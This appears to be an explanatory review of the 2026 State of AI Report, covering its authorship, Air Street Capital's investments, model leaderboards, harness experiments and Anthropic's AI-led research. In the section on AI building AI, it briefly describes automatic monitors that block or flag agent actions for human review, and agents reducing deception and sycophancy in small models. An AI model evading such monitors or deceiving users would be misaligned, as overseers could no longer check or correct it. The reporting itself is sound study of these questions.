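# The State of AI Report 2026 by Air Street Capital: its findings, evidence and forecasts

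## What the State of AI Report is and how it is made

The State of AI Report is a free slide deck about artificial intelligence (AI) that Nathan Benaich, a venture capital investor, has published every year since 2018. It covers research, business, politics and safety, and ends with forecasts for the next twelve months. The ninth edition came out on 8 October 2026 and has 244 slides. The last of its nine forecasts reads, in full, "AGI 2027". AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which roughly means AI that matches people across most intellectual work.

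Benaich publishes the report through Air Street Capital, the venture firm he founded in 2019. Air Street Capital's *State of AI Report*, the firm's index of all the editions, lists the intended readers as "practitioners, policymakers, and the public". The report is easy to confuse with Stanford University's AI Index, which also reached its ninth edition in 2026. The State of AI Report is much closer to one person's reading of the year than the AI Index, which is produced by a steering committee of academics and industry experts, according to UNU's *What the 2026 Stanford AI Index Report Tells Us*.

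Benaich's question-and-answer page, *State of AI Report*, last updated in July 2026, names Ian Hogarth as the report's co-author from 2018 to 2022 and Benaich as its only author since. However, *State of AI Report 2024* (Benaich and Chalmers, 2024) lists both Benaich and Alex Chalmers, then Air Street's platform lead, under "About the authors". Hogarth, like Benaich, was an investor, and he had personal stakes in more than 100 start-ups by the fourth edition.

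In that edition of the *State of AI Report*, Hogarth and Benaich (2021) described their work as "a compilation of the most interesting things we've seen". Benaich still picks what he finds important rather than following the same indicators every year, as a statistical yearbook does, so the deck's length and contents vary. It shrank to 114 slides in 2022, the year safety first got its own section, and grew to 313 in 2025, when Benaich added a survey of more than 1,200 people who work with AI. Even so, *The Year AI Went Industrial*, a review of the 2025 edition on the site of the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, praises the report's "consistent perspective" from one year to the next.

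The team is small. For the 2026 edition, Air Street advertised for a research assistant to work about 30 days between July and September for up to $3,000. The job included making original charts and slides, checking facts and coordinating peer review. This peer review is less strict than a scientific journal's, where an editor picks the referees and can reject a paper. Benaich's team arranges the review, and he decides what to do with the comments. The reviewers can be well qualified, and the 14 whom Hogarth and Benaich thanked in 2021 included the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. But they come from the field that the report covers, and the 2026 edition features Karpathy's own work.

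### The 2026 edition

In October, Benaich released the slides together with a first-person launch essay on the main stories and a set of web pages called "Explore". PyTorchKR's *AI 현황 보고서(State of AI) 2026* (2026), from the Korean community around the programming library PyTorch, is the most detailed outside description. The web pages regroup the slides under nine topics: AI progress, agents, computing infrastructure, business, robotics, science, policy and geopolitics, safety and security, and predictions. Each page opens with a short essay, followed by findings, downloadable tables of evidence, answers to common questions, and a list of sources with the dates they were checked.

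The Korean reviewer was most struck by how often the web pages state what a number does not measure. For instance, a data center company's contracted power is electricity it has signed up for, and readers should not add it to the power already running. A robot's partial score on a task is different from the share of tasks it completes, and governments' pledges are not money spent. PyTorchKR reports that almost every paragraph has caveats like these. They make the web pages better than the essay for checking a figure, because the essay has room for only some of them.

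Some charts on the web pages are out of date, though. In the launch essay, *State of AI Report 2026*, Benaich (2026) mentions "revisions right up to the last minute". PyTorchKR found images on the web pages that predate the final slides, including one with a different trial stage for a drug from the company Enveda. Where a web chart and a slide differ, the slide is the later version.

### The vocabulary

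Benaich writes for people who already know the basic terms. A single experiment from his essay is enough to introduce them.

A *model* is the product of training, in which a computer program adjusts itself to a large body of data. It consists mostly of *weights*, the numbers set during training. Running the model to get an answer or an action is called *inference*. Training is a large expense before release, and each use of the model then adds a small cost for inference.

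An *agent* is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools and reacting to what they return. An agent asked to repair a piece of software might search the files, change a line, run the tests, read the error message and try again. Each step takes more inference. To open a file or run a test, the model needs a *harness*, the software around it that supplies its tools, its context (the text it receives at each step) and feedback on its actions.

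A *benchmark* is a fixed set of test tasks for comparing models. SWE-bench Verified, for example, consists of real bugs from software projects, and a model solves a task when its fix makes the project's tests pass.

In the experiment, researchers tested GLM-5.1, a Chinese model, on 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks. When they changed the harness, the software around the model, but kept the same weights, the success rate rose from 52.5% to 65.5%. Benaich concludes that better tools get more out of existing models. The result also shows that a benchmark score measures a model together with its harness, so a gap between two companies' models in a league table may come partly from their harnesses.

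### Four kinds of evidence

The evidence for the claims in the slides and the essay varies widely in strength, so it helps to check who measured each figure.

The report's figures often come from the company whose product is being measured. For example, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, keeps an internal index of how much of its research Claude does. According to that index, Claude led 26% of the measured work on new models in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Benaich attributes the figure to Anthropic and adds that human researchers set the tasks and supervise. But Anthropic decided which work to measure and what "led" means, and readers cannot recompute the number without its internal data. Such figures may well be accurate, but a flattering definition would be hardest to spot in them.

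Other figures come from organizations with no competing product. Gallup found in March that 71% of Americans opposed an AI data center in their area, while 53% opposed a nuclear plant. Gallup had no stake in the result, and other pollsters can repeat the question. Benaich's role was to choose the poll and place it next to a story about blocked construction projects.

Air Street also compiles its own totals. Benaich puts the pledges of selected "sovereign AI" programs, governments' efforts to secure computing capacity or models under their own control, at about $138 billion. Even if every entry is correct, that total depends on which programs are on the list. The forecast record in State of AI Report (2026) also depends on the compilers' judgment, since Benaich's team grades its own forecasts.

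The material also contains a lot of opinion. Benaich thinks that people who get little value from AI mostly have a "human skill issue", meaning they have not learned to choose and set up the tools. He may be right, but he offers this as his view and cites no study. The Korean reviewer found so much first-person judgment that he marked each instance with a phrase like "the author believes" to separate it from the reported facts.

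The report mixes these kinds of evidence, sometimes within a sentence. Benaich cites data from the firm Standard Metrics showing that young companies built around AI grow faster than companies that added AI to existing software. He then concedes that the data cannot show whether AI causes the faster growth, and adds, "but I suspect that it does". The sentence is honest, but its caveat gets lost because people repeat the suspicion without it.

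### Air Street's stake in the subject

Benaich earns his living from the industry he reports on. His firm, Air Street Capital, says it invests "exclusively in AI-first companies", and it has backed more than 60 of them. In March 2026 it raised $232 million for its third fund, which made it the largest venture firm in Europe with a single general partner, Benaich, according to Tech.eu's *Nathan Benaich's Air Street raises $232M Fund III* (2026). A venture fund makes money when it sells its shares in companies for more than it paid, and the price depends heavily on what other investors believe about the field. Benaich therefore stands to gain if his readers become more confident about AI, especially about the areas where he has invested.

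In the launch essay he is open about several of these holdings. He argues that robotics is close to its "GPT-2 moment", referring to the 2019 language model that gave an early sign of what broad training on text could do. He says he sees this through his investments in Sereact (industrial robots), Wayve (self-driving cars), Black Forest Labs (image generation) and Odyssey (interactive video). He also writes that better predictions of how molecules interact are improving the designs that reach the laboratory, and that he sees this first hand at Profluent, a protein-design company in his portfolio. Air Street has held shares in Sereact since 2023 and later bought more, according to Osborne Clarke, the law firm that advised it on that purchase.

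The disclosure counts in Benaich's favor because readers can allow for a stake they know about, but it is incomplete. The essay gives three examples of AI-assisted medicines in or near late-stage trials, including Enveda's treatment for eczema and asthma. Benaich does not mention there that Air Street Capital lists Enveda among its investments, under "pre-Air Street". In April 2026 the same list also included an unnamed American company working on "frontier evals", or tests for the most capable models, and Benaich writes in the essay that the field needs new evaluations. Readers would want to know about that investment, even though plenty of people with no money in testing companies would agree with him and the old benchmarks are close to their ceilings.

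Air Street's investments probably affect which examples the report includes more than the accuracy of its figures, most of which trace back to a source that anyone can look up. In the essay's robotics section, Benaich describes systems from Skild, Wayve and Odyssey in some detail, and his firm has a stake in two of the three companies. But the section's main numerical result belongs to Skild, which was not on Air Street's April list. He also gives plenty of space to local opposition to data centers, which is bad news for Crusoe and Lambda, two companies on the list that sell computing capacity for AI. The long passages on cyberattacks are less clearly against his firm's interest, because it also invests in security and defense companies.

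Benaich argues that the report is independent because it is "not sponsored by any AI vendor or lab". Nothing in the public record contradicts him. If he is right, no chip maker or AI company commissioned the slides or paid for a place in them, unlike in many industry reports with similar titles. But Air Street, the publisher, has a conflict of interest because it benefits from the report. The firm says that it is best known for the report, and that the research behind it helps to identify technical turning points for its investments.

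The firm also has ties to large AI vendors that a statement about sponsorship does not cover. NVIDIA (2025), the dominant maker of AI chips, named Air Street in September 2025 as one of five venture firms that would join its £2 billion investment in British AI start-ups. Bloomberg's *Nvidia to Invest in UK Firms Including Wayve, Revolut* (2025) reported that NVIDIA's chief executive planned to back companies including Wayve, PolyAI and Synthesia, all three of which are on Air Street's list. In *Air Street Capital partners with NVIDIA on a £2B investment*, Benaich called NVIDIA "the defining company of the AI era" and pointed to his own reports as evidence. In the 2026 essay he calls it the "central bank for AI".

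Air Street has an older link to Google, one of the three companies Benaich now places at the frontier. Jeff Dean, then a senior vice president at Google, invested in an Air Street fund in 2020, as did Twitter, according to Fortune (2020). The backers of the newest fund seem less connected to the industry. Air Street Press, the firm's publication, describes them as American university endowments, foundations, hospitals and institutional investment platforms. Because of the ties to NVIDIA and Google, readers have to check for a business connection each time Benaich praises a company. The ties do not show that either company influenced any slide, and NVIDIA's importance hardly depends on his opinion.

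## Which models lead, and what benchmark scores still show

Benaich describes the competition to train the most capable general AI models as "a three-lab race" between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. In 2025, OpenAI was narrowly ahead and Chinese developers were catching up, according to Air Street Capital's summary of that year's edition.

The claim rests on two public rankings, which had different leaders in early October 2026. On the Intelligence Index, from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon each scored 53. On Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers, Argon was first with a score of 1525. Benaich added "for now", and both models had lost first place by 10 November.

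### Test scores and votes

The Index is a weighted average of test results. The current version, described in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, combines nine benchmarks in four equally weighted categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general. One of the coding benchmarks, FrontierCode 2.0, uses 132 tasks from real software projects to test whether a project's maintainer would accept the model's change. Another benchmark asks 3,000 factual questions and deducts credit when a model guesses instead of declining to answer. Nearly all the material is English text.

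Arena has no answer key, so it relies on visitors to compare answers from two unnamed models. It turns their votes into ratings using Elo, a system from chess in which the gap between two ratings predicts how often the higher-rated side wins. Opus 5.5 led with 1509 until Argon overtook it by 16 points four days later, according to 杨's *Gemini 4 系列包揽 Arena 文本榜前三* (2026). On the usual Elo formula, Argon would win about 52 of 100 votes between the two. The Chinese technology site IT之家 warns in its weekly Arena summary, *AI大模型周榜* (2026), that the votes reflect taste rather than absolute ability and that scores within the margin of error count as ties.

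So the two rankings could easily disagree. A voter can see whether an answer is clear and pleasant to read, but often cannot check a long calculation. The rankings could also disagree because many models let the user choose how much computation goes into an answer, and Arena listed Opus 5.5 at "high" effort, while Artificial Analysis reports it at "max". When Artificial Analysis (2026) rebuilt the Index on 27 October, Opus 5.5 scored 35 at low effort and 58 at max, which cost ten times as much.

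### The ranking going into December

The rebuild also changed the order below first place. GPT-6 Astra rose to 57 and Argon fell to 50, probably because the tests changed rather than the models. New models then took the top three places, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) and its page on *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*.

| Model | Early October (version 4) | 27 October (version 5) | Mid-November (version 5) |
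|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | – | – | 65 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | – | – | 62 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | – | – | 60 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 58 | 58 | 59 |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 53 | 57 | 57 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 53 | 50 | – |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot, China) | – | 46 | 46 |

On this evidence, Benaich's choice of three leading labs looks right, and the case for it is clearer now than when he published. Google's place among them in October depended on a model that was one week old. In early September, Artificial Analysis (2026) had ranked Google seventh among the labs and Meta third.

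Arena ranks a different lab third. In the week of 9 to 15 November, Anthropic had five of the top eight models, Google two and Meta one, according to IT之家, so OpenAI had none. Souissi (2026), in *Google prend la tête, un seul classement ne suffit plus*, also noticed that OpenAI's models do better on standardized tests than with human voters. In the following week's Arena ranking, Google held the first three places, with Carbon at 1527, and Meta's Muse Wonder was fourth at 1511. Fable 5.2, first on the Index, was seventh at 1503, but it led Arena's separate ranking of agents, where Argon was only eleventh.

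The best model therefore depends on the use. The evidence most favors Fable 5.2 for hard tasks with checkable results, if the user can accept an average of 44 minutes and $26.54 per Index task.

### The distance to open-weight models

The best open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download) are Chinese, and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scores highest among them on the Index. When its weights came out in early November, the best open-weight score rose from 32 to 46, still 19 points behind Fable 5.2.

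The apparent gap depends heavily on the tests. The best open-weight model was only 3 points behind the leader under the previous version of the Index, but 12 points behind under version 5, even before Fable 5.2 arrived. One possible reason is that version 5 relies more on private questions, which developers cannot train on. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found open models 8 to 10 months behind on private tests but only 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. Private questions cannot be the whole explanation, though. Kimi K3.1 Pro did worst relative to the leaders on two tests that Artificial Analysis does not list as private, one on scientific research and one on expert questions, so it probably has real weaknesses in those areas.

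Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, measured an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its own index. Arena voters see less of a difference. In late November the older Kimi K3 had 1488 points, so Carbon would beat it in only about 56 of 100 votes. Perhaps most of the questions people type into Arena are too easy for the extra capability to make a difference. K3 had earlier led one of Arena's specialized boards, which Benaich counts as a correct forecast.

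### Why a saturated test stops working

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score near the maximum. Benaich's chart tracks benchmarks from the 2025 edition, and he writes that models are nearing the maximum score within months on mathematics, science and coding tests that should have lasted for years. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) makes the same observation. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions designed to be hard for AI, frontier models gained 30 percentage points in a year. In September, Artificial Analysis dropped GPQA Diamond, a test of scientific reasoning, from its Index because models had saturated it.

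Suppose one model answers 94 of 100 questions correctly and another answers 97. The second makes half as many mistakes, which could matter a lot in practice. But the standard error of the difference, which measures how much it would vary by chance, is also about 3 points, so the test doesn't reliably show which model is better. Some answers may also be marked wrong because of faults in the answer key. Artificial Analysis corrected wrong or ambiguous items in two of its tests this autumn.

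Easy questions also hide real differences between models. CritPt v2 has 70 research-level physics questions, and seven frontier models solved 30 of them in all five attempts. Artificial Analysis now counts only the other 40, on which GPT-6 Astra scores 72% and Opus 5.5 scores 61%. If the 30 easy questions still counted and both models solved them all, the scores would be 84% and 78%, and the gap would shrink from 11 points to 6.

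Replacing old tests restores the differences, but it makes scores from different years impossible to compare. When version 4 of the Index came out in January, the top score fell from 73 to 50, according to The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google locked*. For now, the newest tests leave room for models to improve. In late October the best model passed 46% of FrontierCode 2.0, and six models each led at least one of the nine benchmarks. One of them, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had the top score on a test of work in a computer terminal, the kind of result that a single average hides.

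### The GLM-5.1 experiment

Benaich cites *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) to show how much difference better tools can make. The researchers tested three models, of which Benaich mentions only GLM-5.1. They picked 100 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, keeping the benchmark's mix of difficulty, and ran every model twice with each of three harnesses. Each model's weights, the tasks and the 50-step limit were the same with every harness.

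The minimal harness gave the model its entire history, long tool descriptions and raw error messages. It did not retry failed tool calls or check results. The improved harness summarized older steps and retrieved the relevant ones, offered fewer tools, explained errors in a fixed format and retried failed calls up to three times. The full harness added a self-check at every step, monitored for repeated actions and contradictions, validated the output, and could return to an earlier state when something went wrong.

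| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

In the logs, models using the minimal harness often found a plausible fix but then ran out of steps, lost track of earlier findings or broke something else. The full harness caught more of these problems before the model submitted its work, which may explain why the scores rose. It also raised the cost of GLM-5.1's runs from $12.54 to $21.39.

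Benaich chose the largest of the three gains, GLM-5.1's 13 points. The other two models improved by 8.5 points each, so the average gain was 10 points.

One hundred tasks is a small sample. The standard error of GLM-5.1's score with the minimal harness is √(0.525 × 0.475 / 100), or about 5 percentage points. Two standard errors either way give a range of roughly 43% to 62% for the minimal harness and 56% to 75% for the full one. If the two scores came from separate sets of tasks, the gain would be 13 points with a margin of error of about 13.5, so a gain of zero would be just within that margin.

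That calculation overstates the margin of error, because GLM-5.1 worked on the same tasks each time, so the luck of drawing easy or hard ones mostly cancels out. The margin then depends on how many tasks changed from failure to success or the reverse, which Zhang and colleagues do not report. For example, if 18 tasks had changed to success with the full harness and 5 to failure, the margin would be about 9 points and the gain would lie between 4 and 22. All three models also improved in both runs. The gain is very probably real, but its size is uncertain.

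The experiment gives much weaker evidence about which model is best. With any one harness, the three models score within 5 points of each other, and a gap that small is not enough to rank them on 100 tasks. Zhang and colleagues count six cases, out of nine possible, in which two models swapped places after a change of harness. Three of those six depend on a lead of half a point, which is one extra success in 200 attempts.

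Their main statistic is that the harness caused 7.8 times as much variance as the model. But they deliberately picked models with nearly equal scores on a coding leaderboard, so there was little variance between models to find. They do not claim the ratio is universal, and they limit their thesis to long tasks and comparable models.

The minimal harness may also have been unusually poor. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent systems, reports that Claude Opus solves 76.8% of the full benchmark with mini-SWE-agent, a very simple harness. That is well above the best score in the experiment. The comparison is loose, because the models and tasks differ from those in the experiment, and two Claude Sonnet models solve only 52.8% and 64.9% with mini-SWE-agent. Still, Zhang and colleagues capped each response at 4,096 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), while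 *GLM-5* (2026) reports that the developers of GLM-5.1's predecessor allowed 16,384 in their own tests, so part of the 13-point gain may have come from making up for a handicap.

Later studies are divided. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) tested three newer open-weight models on 642 coding tasks with three harnesses. The choice of model explained 2.7% of the variance in success and the harness only 0.3%, although one model lost 5.8 to 7.5 points with one of the harnesses. The harness affected token use more than success, with Kimi K3 using twice as many tokens per solved task with one harness as with another. Similarly, *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) found that pass rates on a set of spreadsheet tasks varied about as much between two runs of the same harness as between different harnesses.

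The effect seems far larger for agents that operate a computer through its screen. In *Harness Tax for GUI Agents* (2026), which covers 126 harness configurations on 55 tasks, Claude Fable 5's score ranged from about 52 to 88 out of 100. PyTorchKR notes that GLM-5.1's scores on security tests also varied widely with the harness. Good harnesses for ordinary coding may be so similar that switching between them barely affects scores, though a bad one can still ruin a result.

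Rankings should compare models in the same harness, as Artificial Analysis does when it runs FrontierCode in its own. The resulting order applies only to that harness. In *When Agents Fail* (2026), the best harness differed from model to model.

### Is it a "human skill issue"?

Benaich concludes more broadly that skill largely explains why some people get much more out of AI than others. He would like to see walk-in help desks to help with this, especially as more people who aren't programmers use agents.

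The GLM-5.1 experiment partly supports his claim, since the same weights performed better in a better setup. But researchers built all three harnesses, and no ordinary users took part. A direct test would train a randomly chosen half of a group of users and measure how much of the gap closed.

Evidence also suggests that users' skill is not the main limit on how well models do demanding work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, including the two models that lead Epoch's own index. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. Epoch evaluates AI models for a living, so inexperienced use is unlikely to explain the result.

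Models also perform unevenly even when professional testers set them up. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa et al., 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra leads GDPx, a benchmark of 206 tasks in 11 fields, but is weak at software engineering. Artificial Analysis measured a hallucination rate of 59% for the same model, meaning it often guesses when it does not know a fact. A careful user can catch some of those errors, but the tendency to guess is a property of the model.

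Benaich's own experience also fits badly with his slogan. He found Opus 4.6 good, Opus 5 a step back and Opus 5.5 good again, though his skill presumably had not dropped when he used Opus 5. Others might not share his low opinion of Opus 5, which was among the top two models on Artificial Analysis's test of long office projects in September. Arena's voters seem closer to his view, since Opus 4.6 was still in their top eight in mid-November and Opus 5 was not.

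## AI that helps to build AI

Benaich's main figure on this subject is 26%, the share of measured research and development (R&D) work on new models that Claude led in August 2026, according to Anthropic's internal index. Benaich puts the figure under a heading about acceleration, but the index measures how people and Claude divide the work, not whether the work as a whole goes faster. Anthropic and Google gave different answers to that second question this autumn.

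### What "led" means

*Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Anthropic published the index on 17 September, days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the leading labs to slow down. The index appears in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, with figures on how well the company oversees its AI agents and how it divides its computing capacity.

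To build the index, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July 2026 work logs, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into a hierarchy with 378 categories at the most detailed level. Claude then investigated how each kind of task gets done, and a separate Claude model rated how much of it AI does, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026).

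The rating scale comes from an outside paper, Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), which proposes a task list for AI research modeled on a database that economists use to study American jobs. In it, three researchers rated more than 60 tasks from 0 to 5 by how much AI could already do, and called their ratings "quite subjective". The table shows their levels beside Anthropic's results.

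| Level | Who does what | Share of Anthropic's measured work, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 5, autonomous | AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement | None |
| 4, leads | AI does most of the task from a general request; a person supervises, corrects and approves | About 26% |
| 3, collaborates | AI does large parts under close direction; a person makes the decisions and joins the parts together | At least 64% |
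| 0 to 2 | AI helps with parts of the task at most | Under 10% |

So even in the 26%, a person asks for the work and approves the result. That person can't watch every decision, because Anthropic's agents made more than a billion of them in August. An automatic monitor blocked about one in 47,000. A second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, and people review roughly the 50 most urgent, IT之家 reports.

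The jump from under 1% in February to 26% six months later may exaggerate how much Claude improved, because a task counts as led only once it reaches level 4. If many tasks were already near the top of level 3 in February, a modest improvement would have moved them all to level 4 at about the same time. The result also depends on how the categories are weighted. If Claude led half of the categories but those categories took up only a tenth of the researchers' time, the figure would be 50% when counted by category and 10% when weighted by time.

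Having one copy of Claude rate another is also a little uncomfortable, since they may share blind spots. Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several outside organizations in the company and let them monitor figures like this one, which would help.

### From a share of the work to a speed-up

Suppose a research project would take 100 working days without AI, and Claude now leads the tasks that used to fill 26 of them. Even if those tasks took no time, 74 days would remain, so the project would go 100/74, or 1.35, times as fast. If Claude only halved the time those tasks took, the project would go 1.15 times as fast.

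Claude also speeds up most of the other work, since it collaborates on at least 64 of the remaining days. If that work goes one and a half times as fast, it takes about 43 days. With the tasks Claude leads still taking no time and the other 10 days unchanged, the project lasts 53 days, a speed-up of 1.9. The same 26% is therefore consistent with either a small gain or a near doubling, depending on things the index doesn't measure. As long as those 10 days can't be shortened, no improvement in Claude can make the project more than ten times as fast.

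Anthropic has published another number that sounds like a speed-up. In the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, worked out what this could mean for research. (He notes that some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions.) He starts with a standard formula from economics, in which a researcher's output is

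output = code^β × other work^(1−β)

where β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. With β at one half and no change in the other work, eight times the code gives 8^0.5, or 2.83 times the output.

The formula is more generous than the 100-day example because it assumes researchers can make up for scarce thinking time with plentiful code. Kwa allows for this because researchers produced eight times as much code as before. If research needed code and other work in fixed proportions, and coding had taken half the time, they would have had no use for more than twice as much. Either the extra code has some value, or people are writing a lot of code they don't need.

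Some evidence suggests that AI leads programmers to produce unneeded code. In a METR trial in early 2025, programmers wrote about 1.8 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI, although the estimate is rough. Correcting for that, and assuming that AI speeds up the most important code less, lowers Kwa's answer to about 2. He also describes colleagues generating tools they would never have written by hand, such as a viewer for all the dependencies in a project. His best guess for the gain from coding agents is about 2.5.

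That gain is for a researcher, but a lab also needs computing power. An experiment that takes a week on a chip cluster still takes a week even if Claude wrote its code in a minute. Kwa borrows a rule of thumb from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which a lab's pace grows with researchers' output to the power 0.55 and with computing power to the power 0.45. With the same computing power, researchers who are 2.83 times as productive make the lab 1.77 times as fast. Doubling the pace would require them to be about 3.5 times as productive. Eight times as much code may therefore mean less than twice the progress, even before correcting for wordy or useless code.

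The researchers think they gain more. In March, 130 research staff at Anthropic gave a median estimate that their output was about four times what it would otherwise be, according to gentic.news. People are poor judges of this. In the 2025 trial, the programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster, when it had made them about 20% slower. They had less experience with AI than Anthropic's staff, who may not make the same error, but the result is a good reason to prefer measured output. METR (2026) made a similar objection in May to a staff survey that Anthropic had used in its February risk report.

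### A night of autoresearch

Benaich's concrete example of AI research is autoresearch, a project by Andrej Karpathy in which an agent works overnight on the code that trains a model. It runs on a single GPU, the type of chip that most AI training uses.

In each cycle, the agent changes something in the training code, such as the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. It runs the new code for five minutes and compares the resulting model with the best one so far. If the new model is better, the agent keeps the change and builds on it. Otherwise it restores the old code and tries something else. At five minutes each, the agent can run at most 96 experiments in an eight-hour night.

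The short experiments make this possible, but they also limit what the agent can find. A higher learning rate can look good after five minutes and turn out worse over a training run of several weeks. Some ideas help only in pairs, and the agent discards the first because it doesn't help alone. Some useless changes also look like improvements by chance. If one in 20 did, the agent would keep about five of them a night, unless it ran the winners again.

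More importantly, a person has already decided what the agent should improve and how to score it. Much of a frontier lab's work doesn't fit into this loop. Epoch AI's task list includes monitoring large training runs, keeping big clusters of chips working and keeping a released model running reliably. Benaich likewise calls autoresearch the automation of "a useful part of research" and adds that nobody has yet demonstrated sustained improvement without people.

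### Can a model learn scientific taste?

Of the abilities AI still lacks, Benaich is most interested in scientific taste, by which he means choosing which experiments to run, recognizing a promising direction and knowing when to give up on a familiar approach. A lab that can afford only a few large training runs a year needs someone with this taste.

In the essay *Can AI learn scientific taste?*, Benaich argues that the published record may be the wrong material for teaching AI that taste. A paper describes the approach that worked but usually leaves out the alternatives the researchers considered, the attempts that failed and the reasons for stopping. A model trained on papers therefore gets many examples of good decisions and few of the bad ones they competed with. Benaich suggests that models may need to learn from the failures and decisions as well. He hopes for a shift like the one in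 the board game Go, where Google DeepMind's AlphaGo found strong moves that experts had not considered.

The diagnosis is persuasive, but training data can't easily capture what would have happened if researchers had decided differently. A laboratory notebook can show that a team dropped an idea, but not whether the idea would have worked with more time. A model trained on such records might learn the team's habits, including giving up too early. AlphaGo could get past human habits because every game of Go ends with a clear winner and the program could play millions of them. Most research questions take longer and cost more to settle.

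Agents already do very well on tasks where results can be judged quickly. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had AI agents at Anthropic do alignment research, looking for ways to make models behave as intended. The agents reduced ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

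This result is some evidence against Benaich's view, because it suggests that an agent can do without much taste if it can try many things. But the failures were measurable and the models small, so a bad idea wasted little time or compute. The comparison also used the agents' best methods, so it is weaker evidence of how good their typical idea was.

*TASTE* by Baig, Joren and Benton (August 2026) tests models on judgments that can't be checked quickly. Models chose the better of two proposals for safety research, in 92 pairs that experts had already judged. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans and 50% for guessing.

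Even the best result may be luck. With 92 pairs, a model that guessed every time would usually score somewhere between 40% and 60%, and the best result is at the very edge of that range. Sarah Wang (November 2026) repeated the test with newer models in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...*. Two of them scored near chance and one scored slightly below it, which probably means it was guessing too. These models had improved a great deal at mathematics and coding but showed no gain here. The test is limited because it covers only safety research and because people often disagree about which proposal is better, as the human figure shows.

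Anthropic has more encouraging evidence. According to gentic.news, which cites Anthropic's essay on AI that builds itself, the company compared the next steps researchers chose in real work sessions with those a model proposed. The best model's choice was better 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Perhaps choosing the next step is easier when a project is already under way, since the goal is fixed and recent results are in view. Models do badly at choosing between two whole proposals, which is closer to what Benaich means by taste. Anthropic still counted choosing problems and recognizing dead ends among people's strengths.

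The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes three futures from the same essay. In the first, progress stalls. In the second, AI does most of the development while people set the direction, and in the third, AI systems design their own successors. The second and third differ largely in whether AI still relies on human taste. Benaich forecasts that an autonomous AI team will beat human-led research with equal time and computing power. Such a contest would test AI's taste directly, because the AI team couldn't win just by running more experiments.

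### Has progress at Anthropic sped up?

The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data on test results, computing power, headcount and AI use, and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

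The estimate rests mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other reasonable ways to analyze the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

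When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. One possible explanation is that the scores of Anthropic's older models were too low, which would make the later rise in scores look steeper than it was. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do. METR did not rule out either explanation, and said it would not be surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or near 3.

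How much of the extra speed comes from AI is even harder to estimate. METR guesses about 80%, but *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) stresses that this is tentative. If that is right, Anthropic without AI would be going about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain the extra speed, but thinks other causes contributed in late 2025.

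Progress can speed up without help from AI. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. METR's comparison period includes the first reasoning models, so the doubling would be in addition to at least part of that gain.

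Readers have to take much of this on trust. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers go faster. METR was still able to state its main conclusions and say where the gaps were. It took no payment, although Anthropic provided its models free for the work. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, as Chan and Huamani (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Investors might like to hear that its research is speeding up, but regulators might not, so it isn't obvious which finding would have suited Anthropic best.

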